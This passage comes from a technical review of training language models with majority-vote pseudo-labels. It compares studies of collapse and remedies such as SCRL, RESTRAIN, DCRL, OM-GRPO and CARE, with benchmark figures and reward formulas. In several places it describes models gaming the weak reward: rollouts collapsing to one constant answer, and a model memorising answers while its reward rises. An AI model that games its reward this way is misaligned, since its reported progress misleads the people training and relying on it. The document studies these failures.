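When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority vote on training sets of different sizes, only the small sets were safe. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when training keeps returning to the same problems, which should make small sets risky. Every run lasted 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the middle column of the table follows from the set size.

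| Problems in the training set | Average passes over each problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

Repetition can't be the main cause of collapse here, since training on the largest set collapsed with hardly any repetition. Across three random seeds, runs on the set of 32 never collapsed, and runs on the set of 512 always did.

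In a harder test, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of 64 votes. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right. The rollouts increasingly agreed on wrong answers on these problems, much as Wilson and colleagues would expect, but the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. The improvement can't have come from correct labels, and may instead reflect better formatting or the general tendency of Qwen models to improve with almost any reward.

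He et al. attribute the safety of small sets to how little the model changes. They measured the change as KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained and starting models assign to the same text. After 600 steps, the divergence was 0.057 for the set of 32 and about twice that for the set of 512.

Low divergence doesn't reliably indicate safety, though. Ye and colleagues observed near-zero accuracy with low overall divergence, because the answer tokens had changed sharply while the much longer reasoning had not.

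Another explanation is that a small set soon stops producing a training signal. Once the rollouts agree on all 32 problems, training may largely stop before any one answer spreads, whereas a large set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts still disagree. This would fit the results, but He and colleagues didn't test it separately.

Batch size may also have mattered. Wilson and colleagues estimate that for this model, the shared part of the gradients outweighs the problem-specific part only in batches of more than about 43 problems, and He and colleagues used batches of 32. A larger batch might delay collapse, but it didn't prevent it in the run where every answer became 1, which used batches of 128.

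The results support using votes on a small set of target problems, as TTRL does. He et al. also trained directly on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and accuracy rose and then stayed stable. But the boundary between 128 and 512 problems comes from one model trained for 600 steps, so it isn't a general rule.

### Which models tolerate a weak reward

Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. With majority-vote rewards, only the Qwen models with extra pretraining on mathematics kept improving. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on mathematics while its reward rose.

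Wilson and colleagues measured gradients for five models, including this same Llama model, and estimated a cosine of 0.997 between its vote-based and reference-based updates. An almost perfectly aligned first update therefore doesn't guarantee a successful run, although the two studies used different training problems.

Rahman and colleagues also directly tested how well training tolerates wrong labels. They replaced some reference answers with the most common wrong answer among 96 of the model's responses, which imitates a false majority. Replacing up to 30% of the answers made little difference in most settings. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved with 70% of the answers replaced. Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen on graph puzzles, did worse once half or more of the answers were wrong.

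On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whether the labels were right or wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising answers. A very fast rise in reward can therefore be a warning sign. In another experiment, which used correct labels for only eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points.

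Rahman and colleagues point to faithfulness, meaning that the written reasoning supports the final answer, to explain the difference between Llama and Qwen. They had OpenAI's o3 judge this, and on mathematics the reasoning supported Llama's correct answers much less often than Qwen's. Other models mostly agreed with o3, but the researchers checked this on only a small sample. If a model's answers already depend only loosely on its reasoning, it may learn more easily to change the answer alone, as the models that answered 1 or 0 did. A lack of variety doesn't explain the difference, because Llama's responses were more diverse than Qwen's.

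They then tried to give Llama-3.2-3B the missing ability before reinforcement learning. They first pretrained some versions further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Then they fine-tuned the models on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final written solutions.

The version with both the extra pretraining and the reasoning traces did best when the reward was a majority vote, when 70% of the labels were wrong, and when there were only eight training problems. When the model was trained on final solutions without reasoning traces, the extra pretraining didn't help with the majority-vote reward. He et al. likewise found that a Qwen model already trained on reasoning traces kept its reward accuracy above 80%, while a base model's fell almost to zero by step 200.

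Rahman and colleagues still used labels to prepare the model for label-free training, however. They kept only traces with correct final answers, so reference answers had already shaped the model before training began to use the vote as the reward.

### Predicting trainability from the time to collapse

He and colleagues propose using collapse to test which models are worth training. They train a model with majority-vote rewards and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, which they call the Model Collapse Step. They reason that a model whose most common answers are more often right will collapse later, and should also gain more from ordinary training on reference answers.

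Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training with reference answers. The timing of collapse predicted those gains better than the difference between a model's accuracy in one attempt and its chance of at least one success in 256. To save time, He and colleagues chose settings that speed up collapse. The seven tests together took 662 steps and 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion tokens for a full pass of ordinary training on all seven models.

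The correlation comes from only seven models. Three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups. It doesn't establish that the test can reliably rank similar models.

He and colleagues also state that the test needs no reference answers, but this doesn't fit their own definition. Reward accuracy compares the vote's rewards with the rewards that reference answers would give, so someone has to know the answers to tell when it falls below 1%. Training needs no labels, but this monitoring does. A few hundred labelled problems might be enough.

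The 1% threshold can also fail to detect a collapse. When every rollout answers 1, the reward is right on exactly the problems whose answer is 1. In the run by Ye and colleagues, these were about 2.4% of the total, so reward accuracy would have levelled off above 1% even though the model had completely collapsed.

A test without labels could instead count how many distinct final answers a model gives across a batch of different problems. Ye and colleagues tracked this number and found that it fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed, but they didn't test whether it predicts how much a model gains from reference answers.

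## Keeping a wrong majority from taking over

Rewarding a wrong majority answer makes that answer more common, so it wins the next vote more easily. Some remedies change how training uses the model's own samples, for instance by ignoring close votes. Others bring in outside evidence, such as a program's output, a formal proof or a known answer. Only outside evidence can show that a confident majority is wrong, but the first kind of remedy needs fewer resources and can still prevent a lot of damage, because many of the wrong labels come from close votes.

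### Rewarding only clear majorities

SCRL, the method in *What If Consensus Lies?*, gives no positive reward when a vote is weak or close. An answer becomes the pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. SCRL also penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain. These have less than 12.5% of the votes, and their rollouts have at least average entropy, meaning that the model was relatively unsure of each next token. The reward is

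$$R_i = p(a_i)\,\mathbb{1}[a_i = y^+] + \big(p(a_i) - 0.125\big)\,\mathbb{1}[a_i \in \mathcal{N}^-] - 0.1\,\big(H(a_i) - \bar{H}\big)$$

Here p is an answer's share of the vote, y⁺ is the pseudo-label if there is one, and 𝒩⁻ is the set of penalised answers. H is the average entropy of the rollouts that give an answer, and H̄ is the average over all rollouts.

In the earlier group of eight rollouts, four answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 9. The lead of 12 over 15 is exactly 12.5 percentage points, so no answer gets a positive reward, and 9 has just enough votes to avoid the penalty. Only the entropy term is left. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the term's weight of 0.1, so the group still produces a full-sized update towards whichever answer the model was surest of.

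With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 votes per problem, SCRL averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for a plain vote. Most of that gain came from Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems on which the plain vote collapsed. The average gain on the other four was 2.8 points. With Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL did slightly worse than the plain vote on Minerva. The researchers think this model lacked the physics knowledge, so its answers scattered and SCRL withheld the reward too often.

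The penalties seem to matter more than the thresholds. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-3B reached 8.4% with the full method, 3.9% without the thresholds for positive labels, and 1.2% without the penalties, which is below the untrained model's 1.9%. AIME has only 30 problems, but removing the penalties also lowered accuracy on AMC, while removing the thresholds did not. This makes sense because a rare answer is usually wrong, even when it is unclear which common answer is right.

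Yu and colleagues' method, RESTRAIN, uses graded weights instead of a cut-off. It treats every distinct answer as a pseudo-label, with a weight that depends on the answer's vote share. If even the most common answer has too few votes, RESTRAIN sets all rewards to zero and subtracts a fixed amount from every advantage, which makes the model less likely to repeat any of its responses. RESTRAIN also weights each problem by how much the starting model's answers agreed with each other. This weight stays fixed, so it doesn't rise as the model grows more confident during training.

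With Qwen3-4B-Base, RESTRAIN averaged 51.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for a plain vote and 51.4% for training on reference answers. The near-tie with reference answers depends on one benchmark, MMLU-STEM, where RESTRAIN scored 80.9% and training on reference answers scored 73.7%. Without that benchmark, RESTRAIN averages 44.9%, which is still well above the plain vote's 38.7% but below the 46.9% for reference answers.

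Neither method helps when the wrong majority is strong. An answer with 60% of the votes always passes SCRL's thresholds if the next most common answer has less than 40%, and RESTRAIN is designed to give such majorities more weight.

### A second vote from a disturbed model

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, look for answers that survive a disturbance to the model. Their method, DCRL, works as follows:

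1. The policy writes 16 rollouts.
2. A temporary copy of the policy takes one training step that makes its most confident tokens less likely.
3. The copy writes 16 more rollouts.
4. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares, p₀ and p₁:

$$S(a) = \frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a) + p_1(a)}$$

Suppose the answer 12 gets 50% of the original votes but only 20% from the disturbed copy, while the answer 15 gets 30% and 35%. Pooling all the votes would put 12 ahead, by 35% to 32.5%, but the harmonic mean puts 15 ahead, by 0.32 to 0.29, because it is low whenever either share is low. So 15 becomes the pseudo-label. Rollouts that match it get a reward of 1, and those that match only the original majority get 0.5, in case that majority was right.

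DCRL's average over eight benchmarks was 3.6 points above a plain vote with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 1.0 with Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.7 with Qwen3-8B-Base. The two-stage choice of label accounts for little of this gain, at least with the largest model. When Du and colleagues replaced it with the original majority answer, the average over five benchmarks fell only from 56.3% to 56.0%.

The disturbance weakens confident tokens whether they are right or wrong, so the method depends on false majorities being easier to disrupt than correct answers. The paper's mathematical argument assumes that the training step suppresses the false answer. Du and colleagues acknowledge that when the same wrong answer is the most common in both sets of rollouts, DCRL can reinforce it.

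### Limiting what the reward can change

Ye and colleagues accept that some labels will be wrong and try to limit the harm. They trace the collapse, in which the model gives the same answer to every problem, to the answer tokens. Their method, OM-GRPO, still calculates the reward from the final answers but excludes the tokens inside the answer box from the update, so the reward can change only the reasoning and the formatting.

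OM-GRPO also enlarges the vote without sampling more full rollouts. The model is given two of its own solutions and writes a short final answer to the original question. Eight rollouts form 56 ordered pairs, so the pool has 64 answers including the original eight. Each rollout's reward is its answer's share of that pool plus a point for correct format. On nine benchmarks, this worked slightly better than sampling 64 full rollouts and took about a quarter of the time.

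OM-GRPO averaged 35.2% with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, compared with 32.6% for a plain vote and 35.6% for reference answers. It beat the vote by 0.3 points with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and by 1.8 points with Qwen2.5-7B. These gains probably understate its advantage. When a baseline collapsed, Ye and colleagues used the checkpoint that scored best on a labelled validation set, which someone without labels couldn't identify.

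Without the mask, training collapsed again. Letting a quarter of the reward's effect reach the answer tokens was harmless, half caused a slow decline, and three quarters caused a rapid collapse.

Ye and colleagues report an average gain of 4.2 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model from training on the test problems themselves. That average combines single-attempt accuracy with the chance of at least one success in several attempts. Single-attempt accuracy alone rises by 3.5 points for that model and 1.0 for the Llama model, and falls slightly for Qwen2.5-7B.

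The mask blocks a shortcut, but it doesn't correct a mistake in reasoning. If most rollouts misread a question in the same way, OM-GRPO still rewards the misreading.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* makes updates more cautious where votes are split. Its method, PC-Dr.DPO, trains on pairs of rollouts, with one that matches the pseudo-label as the winner and one that doesn't as the loser. Let ν be the probability with which the current policy already ranks a pair in that order. Within each problem, a pair's weight is proportional to

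$$\nu^{1/\beta}, \qquad \beta = \beta_{\text{base}} \times \text{the majority's share of the votes}$$

A smaller majority gives a smaller β, which shifts weight to pairs that the policy already ranks the way the majority does. Training on these pairs would change the policy little. For two pairs with ν of 0.8 and 0.4 and a β_base of 1, the weights are about 0.67 and 0.33 when the vote is nearly unanimous, and 0.94 and 0.06 when the majority is 25%. This shift lowers the upper limit on the size of the update by about a third.

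PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three baselines in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It was better in 18 and tied in four, and in the remaining two of those 24, every method collapsed, including PC-Dr.DPO. Its main benefit over a plain vote is stability. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, plain voting cut Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 53.6% to 46.0%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 64.7%. On MATH-500, PC-Dr.DPO beat the vote by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

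The method targets labels that might change if the model sampled again. It can't detect when the model's most likely answer is wrong, and it is least cautious when that answer has a strong majority. The method also stores the rollouts for a problem once they all agree, and trains on them again if a later majority differs. This raised accuracy by 2.1 points in one test, but it would also restore a unanimous wrong answer that the model had begun to give less often.

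### Checking the votes with code

In Liao and colleagues' tool-weighted vote, a small language model translates each rollout's reasoning into a Python program. If the program's output equals the rollout's answer, the rollout counts as five votes instead of one. Training rewards the rollouts whose answer wins the weighted vote.

This method beat a plain vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. The verifier itself solved only 1.7% of AIME problems, so the policy is very unlikely to have learned the mathematics from it. Verification also saved computation, since 16 checked rollouts per problem gave better results than 64 unchecked ones.

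The checks are noisy. Across three policies, the verifier accepted 41% to 59% of the correct rollouts, and only 25% to 39% of the rollouts it accepted were correct. These figures and its overall accuracy of about 74% imply that it also accepted roughly a fifth of the wrong rollouts. An accepted rollout was about twice as likely to be correct as an average one. Acceptance is therefore useful evidence but not proof, which explains why giving verified rollouts extra votes worked better than discarding every unverified one.

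A program written from a rollout's own reasoning can expose an arithmetic error, but it may repeat a misreading of the question, so it is safer to check the answer against the question itself. In a test on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, the verifier translated each puzzle into logical constraints for a solver to check. A plain vote lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while the verified vote raised it to 78.5%.

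### Requiring a proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the majority answer only if it can be proved in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The system translates the problem and the majority answer into a formal statement and searches for a proof. It checks only that one answer, which reduces computation. If it finds a proof, the rollouts that gave the answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

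If it finds none, rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the original problem, and giving every rollout the same reward would produce no update. Chen and colleagues therefore turn to the minority answers, with a rule they call ResZero:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\,\alpha + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{if rollout } i \text{ gave the majority answer} \\ \alpha\,(z_i - \bar{u}) + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

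Here α is the majority's share of the rollouts, and c sets the strength of the penalty. For a minority rollout, z is the share of the other minority rollouts that agree with it, and ū is the average of z over the minority. The rule penalises the majority and favours the most common minority answer, and the rewards sum to zero.

*JURY-RL*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that its method outperformed other label-free rewards on mathematical reasoning with three models and beat a majority vote when training on test problems. The method matched training on reference answers in single-attempt accuracy and did better when the model had several attempts.

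A checked proof makes a false positive unlikely, provided that the formal statement means the same as the original question. A missing proof is much weaker evidence that the answer is wrong, because the translation may have failed or the search may have stopped too early. ResZero penalises the majority answer whenever a proof is missing, so it pushes the model away from correct answers that are hard to prove. The harm depends on how often the prover fails on correct answers, which probably happens most often on hard problems.

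### Buying labels where they matter

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, buy true labels for some of the problems during training. They value a label by how much it would change the update. If A lists the advantages that the true label would give to a problem's rollouts, and Ã lists those from the vote, the corrective advantage gap is

$$\text{CAG} = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

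Calculating it requires the label, so their method, CARE, has to predict it:

1. A small classifier estimates the chance that the majority answer is right. It uses the model's internal activations, the spread of answers and the lengths of the responses.
2. Training keeps the pseudo-labels with the highest estimates and scales down their advantages according to the estimate.
3. For the other problems, a second classifier predicts the CAG, and CARE buys labels for those with the highest predictions until it has used up the budget.
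4. Training skips whatever is left.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with a budget of 20%. In the third and fourth columns, the problems without a true label kept their majority label.

| Model | Plain vote | Labels for random problems | Labels for the highest true CAG | CARE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
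| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems didn't help, because the wrong pseudo-labels on the rest still caused collapse. CARE can only estimate CAG, but it did better than choosing problems by the true CAG, probably because it also drops doubtful pseudo-labels. When Wang and colleagues dropped all the pseudo-labels and trained only on the bought labels, the other ways of choosing problems improved, though CARE still beat most of them.

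With the smallest model, a 40% label budget matched training on all the labels. Even a 20% budget requires about 3,400 labels per pass, since there are roughly 17,000 training problems.

CARE can also leave a false majority in training if it looks reliable, because it requests labels only for problems that its first classifier flags as unreliable. Using a small part of the label budget on randomly chosen problems that the classifier rated reliable would show how often this happens.

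### How the gains compare

Three of the studies trained Qwen3-4B-Base on versions of the same problem set and tested it on MATH-500:

| Remedy | Before training | Plain vote | With the remedy | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRAIN | 68.0 | 76.3 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| DCRL | 47.4 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.8 |
| CARE, 20% true labels | 31.2 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 83.8 |

The untrained model scored from 31% to 68%, so the test conditions must have differed greatly, and only comparisons within a row are very informative. RESTRAIN closed about three quarters of the gap between voting and reference answers, CARE about half and DCRL about a sixth. A method without labels outperforming one that uses thousands of them would be surprising, and one benchmark is not enough to establish it.

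### One confident false majority

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15. Of 16 rollouts, 12 give the answer 12, three give 15 and one gives 9. The table shows the advantages under different remedies, without SCRL's entropy term and with ResZero's c set to 1.

| Remedy | Twelve rollouts that answer 12 | Three that answer 15 (correct) | One that answers 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
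| SCRL | +0.58 | −1.68 | −1.87 |
| Code-weighted vote, typical result | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Proof required, none found | −0.55 | +2.01 | +0.55 |
| True label | −0.48 | +2.08 | −0.48 |

SCRL hardly changes anything, because a 75% majority easily passes its thresholds. The only answer it penalises is 9, which was losing anyway.

The code-weighted vote could in principle correct the label. If the verifier accepted all three correct rollouts and no wrong ones, the correct answer would win by 15 votes to 12. If it accepted half of the correct rollouts and a fifth of the wrong ones, a correct rollout would be worth 3 votes on average and a wrong one 1.8, so the wrong answer would win by about 22 to 9. At those rates, the correct answer needs 60% as many rollouts as the false majority to have an even chance.

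Requiring a proof reverses the update and has nearly the same effect as using the true label, except that it also rewards the answer 9. But it would give the same advantages if 12 were correct and the prover had failed. It also helps here only because 15 is the most popular minority answer.

The true label is the only remedy in the table that reliably corrects this problem. It is also well worth obtaining, with a CAG of 7.7 out of a possible 8. But CARE might not obtain it, because a 75% majority can look reliable.

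If all 16 rollouts answered 12, every row would contain only zeros, including the row for the true label. GRPO can't reinforce an answer that no rollout gives, so outside evidence has to arrive while some rollouts still give the correct answer.

### Choosing a remedy

If a program can check a final answer directly against the question, as in the knights and knaves puzzles, that check should decide the reward instead of the vote. If the program can check only the calculations, its check should add weight to the vote. A proof requirement suits problems that translate well into formal mathematics, but it's worth first measuring the prover's success rate on problems with known answers. If the prover often fails, skipping unproved problems may be safer than penalising their majority answers.

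If some labels are affordable, the baseline to beat is training on those labels alone, because adding unfiltered majority labels can make the result worse. Pseudo-labels are worth adding only where checks against the bought labels show they are usually right. Part of the budget should go to a validation set, because it's hard to know when to stop training without one.

If neither checks nor labels are available, masking the answer tokens is a sensible starting point because it blocks the collapse into one answer. Withholding rewards from weak majorities addresses a different error and could be combined with masking, although the studies here didn't test the combination. If a stronger model is available, a fixed reward model trained on its judgments is another option. Short runs on a small set of target problems limit the damage further, and a fall in the number of distinct answers across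 different problems is a reason to stop, but none of these precautions will eliminate a confident false majority.
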